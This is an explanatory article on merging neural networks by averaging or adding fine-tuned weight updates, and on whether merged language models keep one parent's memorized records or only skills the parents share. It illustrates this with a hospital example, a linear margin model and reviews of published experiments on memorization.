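# Whether merged neural networks keep each parent's memorized knowledge or only shared skills

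## What merging does to weights, and how memorized content is measured

Model merging combines several neural networks into one. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts. A merge computes each weight of the new network from the corresponding weights of the old ones, with no further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, say that merging specialised models takes little computation, and that the result takes no more computation to run than any one of them.

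Suppose two hospitals start from the same language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, and each trains a copy on its own patient records. Both copies get better at writing discharge letters, but only hospital A's copy was trained on a note about one patient's bad reaction to penicillin. An engineer then averages the two copies, weight by weight. The averaged model may still hold the note, or it may keep mainly the letter-writing skill that both copies learned. A doctor who wants the pooled knowledge of both hospitals would hope the note is kept, while a privacy officer would hope it is lost.

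### The arithmetic of merging

The common starting network is the base model; write all its weights as one long list, θ₀. The two trained copies are the parents, with weights θ_A and θ_B. Subtracting the base from a parent leaves the parent's update, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call a task vector:

τ_A = θ_A − θ₀

Averaging takes the mean of the parents' weights. For N parents,

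θ_avg = (θ₁ + … + θ_N) / N = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τ_N) / N

The second form is more useful because it shows that the average keeps θ₀, which every parent shares, in full and scales each update by 1/N. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in A's copy and still 0.50 in B's, the average is 0.54, so half of A's change is lost. The shares can also be unequal, as long as they sum to one. *Model soups* (2022) proposed averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model (fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network). The usual practice was to keep only the best version.

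Task arithmetic drops the requirement that the shares sum to one. It adds up the updates and multiplies the sum by a scale λ:

θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_N)

Setting λ = 1/N is the same as averaging, and λ = 1 adds every update in full, so the hospitals' engineer decides how much of A's update to include by choosing λ. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by trying values on held-out test data. If that data tests only letter-writing, nobody has checked how well the merged model recalls individual records at the chosen λ.

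Large scales cause problems because the updates interfere with each other. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, which keeps only the largest changes in each update, picks for every weight the direction (up or down) with the greater total movement, and averages only the changes in that direction. The average leaves out zeros, so a large change made only in A's copy is not diluted, apart from a final scale factor. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which prepares updates for merging. It sets a randomly chosen fraction p of each update's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that each update has fewer nonzero entries but the same expected effect on each layer's output.

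A parent need not be a full copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the base model and train only a small addition to its weight matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns,

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. A constant factor usually scales the product. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the two factors hold 65,536 numbers between them, against about 16.8 million in the full matrix. The pair B, A is a LoRA adapter, and the scaled product BA is its update, so the formulas above apply to it.

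An adapter's update is the product of two matrices, B and A, but people sometimes average the Bs and As separately and then multiply the results. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mostly Reading* that this gives each adapter's own update a weight of 1/N² instead of 1/N, which for two parents is a quarter instead of a half. It also adds products of one adapter's B with another's A, which were not in any parent. Dividing each summed matrix by √N restores the 1/N weight but doesn't remove these mixed products. Their own first runs contained the scaling error, and they mistook the resulting decline for an effect of merging. This error is therefore the first thing to check for when someone reports that merging adapters caused forgetting.

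### Why the parents need a common base

Merging generally works only when the parents started from the same base model. The order of the hidden units in a layer (the intermediate values a network computes between input and output) is arbitrary. If two units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Two networks trained from separate random starts settle on unrelated arrangements. For example, one network might have a two-unit layer with a drug-name detector first and a date detector second, while the other has them in the opposite order. Averaging the two layers produces two identical units, each a mix of both detectors, so the merged layer can no longer tell drug names from dates. Fine-tuning from a common base mostly leaves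 each unit in its role, so the parents' weights correspond position by position.

Researchers check whether two parents are compatible by measuring the loss, the model's average prediction error, along the straight line between their weights, θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B. If the loss never rises noticeably above that of the worse parent, the pair has linear mode connectivity. Under Song and Zheng's bound, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most (K/8)·‖θ_A − θ_B‖², where K limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The bound stays small when both parents have moved only a short way from the same base model, because their weights are then close together.

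Linear mode connectivity makes a merge usable but guarantees very little about rare content, because the loss is an average over some body of text. One patient's note is a tiny part of that text, so the hospitals' merged model could have low loss on hospital notes in general and retain nothing of that note.

Merging does not strictly require a common base. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2022 conjecture that independently trained networks lie in a single low-loss region once their units are suitably reordered, and later work that supported it by searching for the reordering. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have further symmetries, such as rotations of their internal coordinates. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) proposes learning the aligning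 transformations for both parents at once, in models with billions of weights. The hospitals do not need this alignment because their copies began as the same file.

### Skills, facts, texts and episodes

A parent model may have learned several kinds of things, and a merge may not affect them all in the same way. A skill, such as turning ward notes into a discharge letter, applies to patients who weren't in the training data. A fact is a single piece of information that stays the same however it is worded, such as that hospital A's protocol starts a certain drug at 5 mg. A verbatim text is an exact string of words, including any misspellings. An episode is the record of a particular event or interaction, such as that on the night of 3 March a patient had penicillin and developed a rash, and the doctor on call switched her to another drug.

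Episodes, texts and facts overlap. An episode usually reaches a model as a text, which can be split into facts about the patient, the drug and the date. These facts form an episode because they belong to one occasion, but a model might answer a question about each of them without having kept them together. An episode is also the nearest thing in a language model to what philosophers of personal identity mean by a memory, which matters when asking whether the product of a fusion is psychologically continuous with both originals. A network may also complete a sentence word for word and still fail a plain question about it, because (as Pulici and colleagues note, citing Allen-Zhu and Li) the way a training text presents a fact affects whether the fact can be retrieved later.

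A second division cuts across this one, separating what both parents learned from what only one did. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) draw it using test scores. They argue that nobody can read knowledge directly off the weights, so they choose a dataset that probes some part of it and score each parent. The knowledge is shared if both parents do well and unshared if there is a gap between their scores. This definition is workable, but the classification depends on the dataset. The same two hospital models would have shared knowledge when tested on discharge letters but unshared knowledge when tested on A's patients.

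### Measures of memorized content

The most direct measure is likelihood. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and training on a text raises it. The raw figure means little by itself. As Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, point out, any decent model of English finds a familiar nursery rhyme more probable than a string of random words, even if only the random words were in its training data. Zaman and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model:

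LR(x) = p_reference(x) / p_model(x)

With the base model as reference, a ratio of 1 means that training did not change the probability of text x. A lower ratio indicates more memorization, but A's copy will assign a higher probability to every note from hospital A, including notes it never saw, because it has learned the hospital's writing style. Unseen notes from the same source are needed to tell style from memorization. Even then, a text can become more probable without the model being able to produce it or use the information in it.

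Planting a secret gets rid of the style problem. Carlini and colleagues insert a sentence such as "The random number is", followed by nine random digits, into the training data. They call it a canary, after the bird in the coal mine. No skill helps to predict the digits, so any preference for them must come from having seen them. The test ranks the planted number among all possible fillings by the probability the model gives each, and turns the rank into a score called exposure:

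exposure = log₂(number of possible fillings) − log₂(rank)

A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values, so its exposure is about 30 if the model ranks it first and 1 if it ranks in the middle of the list. High exposure shows that the model assigns the number a higher probability than the alternatives, but not that the model will generate it. Canaries are also designed to be unlike anything else in the data, so the way a merge affects them may be a poor guide to how it affects a fact connected to much else the model has learned.

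Extraction tests ask for the writing-out itself. The tester splits a training text in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it continues with exactly the second. The usual version lets the model take the single most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, and tries once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, object that this misses memorized text. If the right token comes second at one point, the continuation goes off course and the test records a failure, though the whole passage may be quite probable. They let the model choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and ask how many tries it takes. If one try succeeds with probability q, then n tries succeed at least once with probability

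1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.01, 230 tries give a 90% chance of producing the text at least once. This matters for merging in particular because if a merge cuts q from 0.9 to 0.01, a single-try test may report the text as gone even though someone could still extract it with repeated tries. Both single-try and repeated-try tests find only texts that the tester already has and thinks to try, and exact matching misses correct paraphrases.

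To check whether a model has memorized facts, testers ask closed-book questions. These leave the source document out of the prompt, the text the model receives, so the answer has to come from the weights. But the model may have known the answer before it was trained on the document, or guessed it. Pulici and colleagues also worry that closed-book scores partly reflect whether answers have the right form, which a model can learn from practice questions without learning the content. They prefer a cloze test, a statement with one blank ("Hospital A starts this drug at ___ mg"), phrased in a way that no training example used. The model can still guess correctly, and a correct answer in different words may be marked wrong.

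An open-book question puts the source document in the prompt. This is a sensible test for a system that will look documents up when it is used. It is the weakest of these measures of memory, though, because a model that had never seen the penicillin note could read it in the prompt and score full marks. None of the question formats tests memory of a whole episode unless the questions require the model to connect its parts.

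### What a retention figure needs beside it

Papers often report retention as the merged model's score divided by the parent's. Suppose that on a cloze test about A's records the parent scores 0.60 and the merged model 0.50. Retention is 0.83, and it sounds as if the merge had kept most of what A's copy knew. Now suppose the base model, which never saw a record, scores 0.48. By the same division it "retains" 0.80. Pulici and colleagues therefore also compute the share of the parent's *advantage* that survives:

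share = (merged − base) / (parent − base)

Here that is 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%.

Even the 17% may have nothing to do with A's patients. Suppose hospital C fine-tuned the same base model in the same way on its own records, and its model also scores 0.50 on the test about A's records. Then the small gain over the base model probably comes from general familiarity with hospital notes or the test format, and there is no evidence that the merged model kept A's content in particular. This comparison with an unrelated sibling is the one people most often leave out. Scores vary a good deal from one sibling to another, so Pulici and colleagues average over five.

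The fourth comparison is joint training, in which one model is trained on A's and B's records together. If the joint model scores 0.59, a single network had room for both hospitals' records and the loss comes from the merging. If it also scores 0.50, the trouble may lie in the network's capacity or training rather than in the merge. Pulici and colleagues treat joint training as a reference point, not an upper limit, which seems right because the joint model might have had too little training.

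All four need the same test items and the same settings, including the numerical precision of the weights. The share is also less stable when its denominator, the parent's advantage over the base model, is small. If A's copy had beaten the base model by 0.02 instead of 0.12, a change of 0.01 in the merged model's score would move the share by 50 percentage points.

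## Why averaging should favour what the parents share

An average of two copies contains half of each copy's changes. Half a change is enough to produce the right answer to some questions but not others, depending mostly on how strongly the base model favoured a wrong answer. A small linear model with invented numbers illustrates this exactly, though real networks are not linear.

### The margin of a single fact

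Hospital A's records show that one patient reacted to penicillin. When asked which drug she reacted to, a model gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest score. An answer that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the base model, "ibuprofen" scores d higher than "penicillin", so the margin is −d. Training a copy of this model on A's records raises the margin by g, and the copy answers correctly if g exceeds d.

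In a linear model, changing a weight by one unit always moves the margin by the same amount. Let s be the list of these amounts, one per weight. An update τ then moves the margin by τ·s, the sum over all weights of the change times the amount, and A's gain is g = τ_A·s. Averaging N parents, of which only A learned the fact, gives

margin = −d + (τ₁·s + … + τ_N·s)/N = g/N − d + e

where e stands for the side effects of the other updates on this question, also divided by N. If all N parents learned the fact equally well, the sum contains g N times, the division cancels, and the margin stays at g − d. The division by N therefore costs nothing for what every parent learned, while a fact that one parent learned keeps only 1/N of its gain.

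The merged model's margin is the mean of the parents' margins, and a positive margin means a correct answer. If A's copy has a margin of 1 and B's copy, which never saw the note, is still at −2, the merged model has a margin of −0.5 and answers "ibuprofen". The table gives the margins for three facts when the side effects are zero.

| Gap d | Gain g | A's copy | Average of two, only A learned it | Average of four, only A learned it | Any average, all learned it |
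|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 3 |

A fact that only one parent learned survives averaging if g is greater than N times d. The top-row fact fails in any average, the middle-row fact survives with up to five parents, and the bottom-row fact survives with two but not three. If k of the N parents learned a fact, the margin is kg/N − d, so the bottom-row fact would survive an average of four parents if two of the hospitals had recorded it.

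The same arithmetic applies to skills. B's copy learned letter-writing from B's patients, but the skill carries over to A's patients, so both updates push the margin the same way on any discharge letter. The updates don't have to be similar to do this. Suppose a network has two weights and s = (1, 1). If A's update is (3, 0) and B's is (0, 3), the updates are orthogonal (at right angles, with a cosine of zero), yet each has a gain of 3, and so does their average, (1.5, 1.5). This may be how the document adapters of Pulici and colleagues share a skill at reading even though their updates are nearly orthogonal, with a mean cosine of 0.0066.

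### A threshold in the answers

The linear model predicts that, as the number of parents grows, the merged model will answer a question correctly until the margin falls below zero, and wrongly after that. The probability of the right answer changes smoothly throughout. If "penicillin" and "ibuprofen" were the only possible answers, the top-row fact would have a probability of 12% in the base model, 73% in A's copy, 38% in the average of two and 22% in the average of four. A single-try test would count the fact as lost in both averages, although a likelihood test would show that it is still more probable than in the base model.

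Verbatim text should be more fragile than a fact, because the model has to rank the right token first at every step. If each token of a 50-token passage had an independent 95% chance of staying above the threshold, the whole passage would survive only about 8% of the time.

The threshold also favours facts that the base model was already close to predicting. The top two rows of the table have the same gain, but only the one with the small gap survives. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar gap, measured in the base model's probabilities, predicts which single facts survive a merge. Even an obscure fact can have a small gap. A random ward number does, because the base model gives no other number a much higher probability. A patient's reaction to a drug that almost nobody reacts to has a large gap, because the base model gives a high probability to a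 different answer. Under this threshold model, surprising facts are therefore at greater risk than arbitrary ones.

Training for longer should also help a fact survive averaging. The usual training loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct answer rises, even after the parent already answers correctly, so further passes over the same note raise g without changing the parent's test score. The top and bottom rows could show the same fact after two different lengths of training. Parent A answers correctly in both cases, but the fact survives in an average of two models only after the longer training. Two parents with the same test score could therefore lose very different amounts of knowledge in a merge.

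### Adding the updates in full

Task arithmetic with a scale of 1 avoids the dilution. The margin becomes g − d plus the side effects of the other updates, which are also added at full strength. Suppose each of the other updates shifts A's margin by a random amount, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Adding four updates leaves the top-row fact with an expected margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so it survives about 88% of the time. With sixteen updates, the standard deviation rises to 1.94 and the chance of survival falls to about 70%. Averaging four updates instead would reduce the standard deviation to 0.22, but the expected margin would be −1.25, so the fact would almost certainly be lost.

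Shared content has the opposite problem at full scale. If all four parents gained 3 on some feature of discharge letters, the sum gains 12, and a margin that was 1 in every parent becomes 10. That is far outside the range produced by training, and the merged model might treat every text as a discharge letter. An engineer who tunes the scale on letter-writing alone therefore has a reason to choose a scale near 1/N, where the model recalls unshared facts worst.

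Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove a related result for a one-layer transformer. Each task is to tell which of two opposite patterns is more common in an input, and the correlation α between two tasks runs from −1 to 1. The merged model takes the first task's update in full and the second's at scale λ. It provably has a low error on both tasks if α is at least zero and

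λ ≥ 1 − α + β

where β is a small constant, and the bound on the first task's error grows by β times the size of λ. Unrelated tasks (α = 0) thus need roughly the whole second update, while tasks with a correlation of 0.8 need about a fifth of it. No λ works for tasks that contradict each other. Li and colleagues also prove that for partly aligned tasks a small positive λ leaves the second task unlearned, which amounts to a threshold.

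They tested this on an image model that had to tell odd digits from even ones, with colour as a clue to the answer. The best scale for the second update was 0.2 when the colour clues agreed across the two tasks, and 1.4 when only one task had them. When the clues contradicted each other, even the best scale left accuracy at 80% on one task and 63% on the other. The theorem fits the idea that related parents need less of each other's updates, but it doesn't cover averaging, because it always adds the first update in full. Its tasks are also patterns that recur in every example, so they are closer to a skill like letter-writing than to memorized knowledge like one patient's note.

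### How one update disturbs another

So far the side effects have been a single number, e. To see where they come from, it helps to treat a weight matrix as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

A key k is the pattern of activity that a question produces inside the network, and a value v is the push that the matrix then gives towards an answer. If the keys have length 1, feeding in the first key returns

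W k₁ = v₁ + (k₂·k₁) v₂ + …

The first term is the stored answer, and the rest leaks in from other memories in proportion to the overlap of their keys. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that learning one fact has this form in a one-layer transformer whose output matrix alone is trainable. If h is the activity that the question produces, and u_old and u_new stand for the old and new answers, the smallest update that changes the answer is

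ΔW = (u_new − u_old) hᵀ / ‖h‖²

This update swaps the answers exactly on the question it was made for, where the activity is h. On another question, with activity h′, it makes the same swap scaled by (h·h′)/‖h‖².

Suppose hospital B has a patient with a similar name who reacted to codeine, and the keys for the two patients overlap by 0.3. If B's update pushes "codeine" up by 5 on the question about its own patient, at full scale it also pushes "codeine" up by 1.5 on the question about A's patient. If "codeine" was the runner-up there, trailing by 1, it would become the top answer.

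Two nearly orthogonal updates can still interfere, so the cosine between them is a poor guide to interference. For updates v₁k₁ᵀ and v₂k₂ᵀ, this cosine is the cosine between the values times the cosine between the keys. If the values, which encode the answers, are orthogonal, the updates are too, even when the keys are identical and the merged network produces both answers to the same question.

Nonlinearity gives the parents' updates more ways to interfere. Many units output zero unless their input is positive. Suppose the base model gives such a unit an input of −1 on A's question, and A's update adds 1.5 through one incoming weight, so that the unit outputs 0.5. B's update subtracts 0.6 through a different incoming weight. The updates are orthogonal because they change different weights, but together they leave the input at −0.1, so the unit outputs zero and A's signal is lost. In a deep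 network, B's change to an early layer can also alter the key that A's change to a later layer depends on.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give a name to the absence of such effects. A network is weight-disentangled for a set of tasks if, on any input x that belongs to task t,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t)

and if inputs that belong to none of the tasks get the base model's output. The α's are the scales. To measure how far a real network falls short, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two tasks and count how often the model with both updates predicts something different from the model with only the relevant one. In CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, this error was small near the base model and grew when the scales went above 1. Pretraining seems to produce the property. When they fine-tuned copies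 of a randomly initialized network on eight image tasks, the copies averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding up the updates gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network.

Even perfect disentanglement would remove only the side effects of merging, and averaging would still dilute a fact that the parents do not share. The right-hand side of the definition contains α_tτ_t, the update at its reduced scale, so with α_t = 1/N the merged model behaves like the base model plus 1/N of A's update. The experiments also use whole image-classification tasks whose inputs do not overlap, and two patients on similar wards are much harder to keep apart than photographs of cars and satellite images.

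### Facts that have to work together

Some questions need a fact from each parent. Suppose A's copy learned that Mrs Hale's doctor is Dr Osei, and B's copy learned that Dr Osei works at the Northgate clinic. A merged model that kept both facts might still fail to answer "Where does Mrs Hale's doctor work?"

Chen and colleagues argue that summing the two adapters will not produce this inference. In their one-layer model, the question about Mrs Hale's doctor's workplace shares part of its key with "Mrs Hale's doctor" and part with "Dr Osei's workplace". Each update therefore responds partially, and the output is a mixture of the two stored answers. The question doesn't name Dr Osei, so once B's update holds the workplaces of many doctors, nothing distinguishes his from the others. Reweighting the adapters doesn't help, because it changes only the proportions of the mixture.

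A deeper network could in principle do better, with an early layer retrieving Dr Osei's name and a later one looking up his clinic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only a single layer, so they tested larger models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live, then asked where someone's spouse lives. With only these two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10%, even when they prompted the model to reason in steps.

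Accuracy rose to between 74% and 95%, depending on the model, only when both adapters had also trained on worked examples of the two-step reasoning. These examples were about invented people and places that did not appear in the test. Without the written-out steps, accuracy was 12% or less. Worked examples that used partly different relations, such as where someone studies, still brought most of the models above 80%. These runs used Arrow, a method that sets how much to use each adapter based on the input, so they don't show that a fixed average would do as well.

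So the adapters held the separate facts in usable form but lacked a procedure for joining them, which worked once both had learned it. Merging only partly explains the low scores, however. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that a single language model also struggles to combine two facts unless it writes out the intermediate step.

### Where memorized text sits in the weights

The linear model treats A's note and A's letter-writing alike, and the outcome for each depends on how many parents learned it. The two may also occupy different parts of the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a difference in OLMo-2, a language model with openly available training data.

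They use curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. The loss on one memorized text is sharply curved in certain directions, because a small change to the weights in those directions spoils an exact recitation. But different texts depend on different directions, so each of these directions looks nearly flat in an average over many texts. Directions that serve many texts keep a high curvature in the average because the contributions add up. The argument resembles the one for averaging parents, with training texts in place of hospitals.

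Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens, using the activity that enters each weight matrix and the error signals that come back to it. They then removed the flatter directions from parts of three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. Word-for-word recitation of memorized passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities fared very differently:

| Kind of task | Share of original score left after the edit |
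|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy hardly changed for common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original for who runs a company. The results don't divide neatly into memory and ability, since arithmetic suffered more than closed-book recall. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may rely on narrowly used directions, and they caution that flat directions could contain precise mechanisms as well as memorized text.

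If fine-tuning follows the same pattern, A's note lies mostly in directions along which B's update barely moves the weights. B's update then does nothing to reinforce the note, so nothing offsets the dilution from averaging. But B's update also does little to disturb the note, so adding the updates at full scale should preserve it fairly well. Moving along flat directions barely changes the average loss, which would also explain why an averaged model can seem to work well after losing individual records. All this is inferred from an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues deleted directions in one model and did no merging.

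Curvature also does not reliably measure memorization of individual items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines a different quantity in image generators, curvature with respect to the input. This curvature can show that a model as a whole has started memorizing, but not exactly when it started or how often a particular image was copied.

### Where the linear model may fail

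The assumption that half an update gives half the gain is the one most likely to fail. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around the base model and applying the same updates. For the smallest model with eight updates added, average accuracy was 71% with the real network and 57% with the approximation, so the real network depended on effects that the approximation leaves out.

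Such effects could raise or lower the margin. If recalling a fact takes a change in one layer and a matching change in another, halving both leaves a quarter of the gain. In an average of two models, the bottom-row fact (g = 5, d = 2) would then have a margin of −0.75 instead of 0.5. If the gain levels off, so that the first half of the update produces 80% of it, the same fact would have a margin of 2, and even the top-row fact would still be recalled, with a margin of 0.4.

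Shared skills could also do worse than the linear model predicts. The two parents may have learned the same skill through different mechanisms, and averaging those mechanisms may not produce one that works. Song and Zheng cite a finding by Lubana and colleagues that models relying on fundamentally different features cannot be joined by a straight path of low loss. A common base model makes such a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out.

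An engineer can test the linear assumption for these facts by comparing the averaged model's margin on each question with the mean of the parents' margins. If the network were linear, the two margins would be equal, even with side effects included, so any difference comes from nonlinearity.

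## Experiments with memorized text and planted shortcuts

In *Fuse to Forget*, a 2023 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2024, Zaman and colleagues put forward two hypotheses about averaging. Knowledge that the parents share survives, and knowledge that is unshared and independent tends to be forgotten. Their formal version says that the merged model's score on any test lies between the parents' lowest and highest scores:

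min score(θᵢ) ≤ score(θ_avg) ≤ max score(θᵢ)

The inequality requires the merged model to score about the same as its parents when the parents score alike. If their scores are very different, it allows almost any result, including a merged model that keeps all of its best parent's knowledge. The formula therefore captures only the first hypothesis, and the evidence for forgetting comes from the experiments.

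### Planted rules

Zaman and colleagues trained copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They inserted made-up tokens, here called X and Y, into part of the training data and set each label there by a rule about those tokens, whatever the review said. The order rule makes a review negative if X comes before Y and positive if Y comes first. The context rule sets the label by whether X or Y appears together with a third token. Each copy learned one of these shortcuts to over 95% accuracy and also learned to judge ordinary reviews. Labels in the shortcut test follow the rule, so a model that judges only the review's sentiment scores about 50%.

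They then tested models at points on a straight line between the weights of the order-rule copy and those of the context-rule copy. All of these models stayed accurate on ordinary reviews, but those near the middle had lost both shortcuts. In a second experiment, both copies learned the context rule and each also learned a rule of its own. The context rule survived with a small drop in accuracy, while the other two were mostly lost.

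A shortcut is closer to a skill than to a fact because it applies to reviews the model has never seen, but averaging still destroyed it. This suggests that whether something survives averaging depends on how many parents learned it, rather than on whether it is a skill or a fact. If only hospital A's copy had learned a certain way of abbreviating drug names, averaging could erase that habit as well as the penicillin note.

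The largest test averaged six copies, each with a different shortcut. Accuracy on every shortcut fell to about chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews was significantly higher than the individual copies achieved. A model trained jointly on all the data kept most of the shortcuts, so a single network could hold most of them.

Dilution would explain this loss, since each rule keeps only a sixth of its gain, but some of the rules contradict each other. One labels a review by whichever token comes last, so a review with X and then Y is negative under the order rule and positive under this one. Two others give opposite labels whenever one X and one Y appear. Zaman and colleagues describe seven rules, and any six of them include at least one contradictory pair, so interference probably caused part of the loss. The order and context rules do not contradict each other, which makes that pair better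 evidence for dilution.

Another pair of copies shows a problem with defining shared knowledge by test scores. One copy learned to label reviews by X or Y alone, and the other did so only when the third token was present. The first rule covers every case of the second, so both copies scored perfectly on the test for the second rule and, by that measure, shared the knowledge. Yet accuracy on the shortcut tests dropped partway along the line between them. Zaman and colleagues think that one rule replaces the other along this line and that the two almost never work at the same time. Two parents that give the same answers using different rules may therefore lose some of those answers when merged.

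Zaman and colleagues' experiment with social bias is weaker evidence of forgetting. They trained one tweet classifier on data in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, and another on data with the same imbalance between young and old authors. Merging the two reduced the gap in predictions between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gap between men and women from 0.122 to 0.047, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. But joint training on both datasets also reduced the gaps, to 0.099 and 0.033. Pooling a dataset that has an 80/20 imbalance with a balanced one of equal size reduces the imbalance to 65/35, so a model can become less biased here without forgetting anything. Zaman and colleagues also used the bias scores to choose the mixing proportions.

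### Which weights the rules depend on

To explain these results, Zaman and colleagues propose that different networks use similar weights for shared knowledge and distinct weights for unshared knowledge. They tested this with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to each weight. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the label with respect to that weight. Scale the values so that they add up to 1 in each network, and call them f_j in one and g_j in the other. The measure of overlap then simplifies to

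overlap = Σ √(f_j g_j)

This is 1 if both networks depend on every weight to the same degree, and 0 if they depend on entirely different weights.

The test used 200 reviews. To test the shortcuts, Zaman and colleagues reversed each review's label and inserted tokens that pointed to the reversed label, so that only the shortcut gave the right answer. In two pairs of models, the overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for the ordinary task and 0.69 and 0.68 for the shortcuts.

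The difference is in the predicted direction but is modest. In a network with only two weights, an overlap of 0.81 would mean that each network had 79% of its sensitivity in a different weight, and an overlap of 0.68 would raise this to 87%. One of the two pairs is also the broader and narrower rules, which are hardly independent. Averaging can explain the forgetting without separate locations, because it divides an unshared update by N wherever the update is. The experiment by Merullo and colleagues is stronger evidence that memorized text has partly separate locations, because recitation failed when they deleted those parts of the weights.

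### Memorized news articles

For memorized text, Zaman and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained three copies for ten passes on 3,000 news articles each, of which 1,000 were common to all three sets. (Each "article" was really a block of 1,024 tokens, because they first packed the articles together.) They then averaged the three copies and compared the probability of the training text with its probability under the base model. For a set D of articles, the average likelihood ratio is

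ALR(D) = (1/|D|) Σ exp(E_model(x) − E_base(x))

where E(x) is minus the log-probability of article x. A lower ratio means more memorization. The base model scores exactly 1.00, because its exponent is zero. This version comes from the appendix. The one in the body of the paper takes the exponential of the ratio itself and would give the base model 2.72, which doesn't match the reported results.

The appendix also defines E as a sum over all tokens in an article, but the reported numbers fit an average per token. On unseen articles, the perplexity of A's copy (the exponential of its average loss per token) is 35.25, 1.5 times the base model's 23.50. The copy's likelihood ratio on the other parents' articles is also about 1.5. A ratio of 0.22 therefore means a typical token became about 4.5 times as probable.

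| Model | Ratio on A's own articles | Ratio on articles all three saw | Perplexity on unseen articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.50 |
| A's copy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.25 |
| B's and C's copies | 1.49–1.50 | 0.22 | 35.81 |
| Average of the three | 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.63 |
| Joint training | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.45 |

The merged model remembers the shared articles almost as well as its parents do, but it keeps only part of A's memory of its own articles. It scores 0.66 on those, much worse than A's 0.22. A's advantage over the base model is 0.78 and the merged model's is 0.34, so about 44% of the advantage remains on this scale. A single network could have held much more, since joint training reached 0.32.

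The 44% figure does not account for all the fine-tuned models becoming worse at predicting news in general. Zaman and colleagues do not correct for this, but their results make a correction possible. The merged model's perplexity is 1.30 times the base model's on unseen articles and 0.66 times on A's articles. Training on A's articles therefore made their tokens about twice as probable as they would otherwise be. For A's copy, the same comparison gives a factor of about seven. On a logarithmic scale, where the effects of separate updates should add up, these factors are 0.69 and 1.93, so the merged model kept 36% of the advantage. The linear model predicts a third for a merge of three parents.

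Applying the same calculation to their other runs with GPT-2 gives similar agreement:

| Parents | Training passes | Merged model's ratio on one parent's articles | Same ratio on unseen articles | Share of log advantage kept | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.49 | 1.35 | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.66 | 1.30 | 36% | 33% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.76 | 1.28 | 27% | 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 37% | 33% |
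| 3 | 20 | 0.70 | 2.40 | 35% | 33% |

Averaged over thousands of tokens, the loss is close to plain division by N. Individual tokens may behave differently, so a fact that depends on one token could be retained much better or worse than the average.

The last two rows also bear on the prediction that longer training helps unshared content survive a merge. The raw ratio barely changed, from 0.68 after five passes to 0.70 after twenty, but the merged model's advantage on A's articles over unseen articles grew from a factor of 1.4 to 3.4. This supports the prediction, although the merged model also became much worse on unseen text, with perplexity rising from 23.12 to 56.33. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, also argue that overtraining the parents harms the merge.

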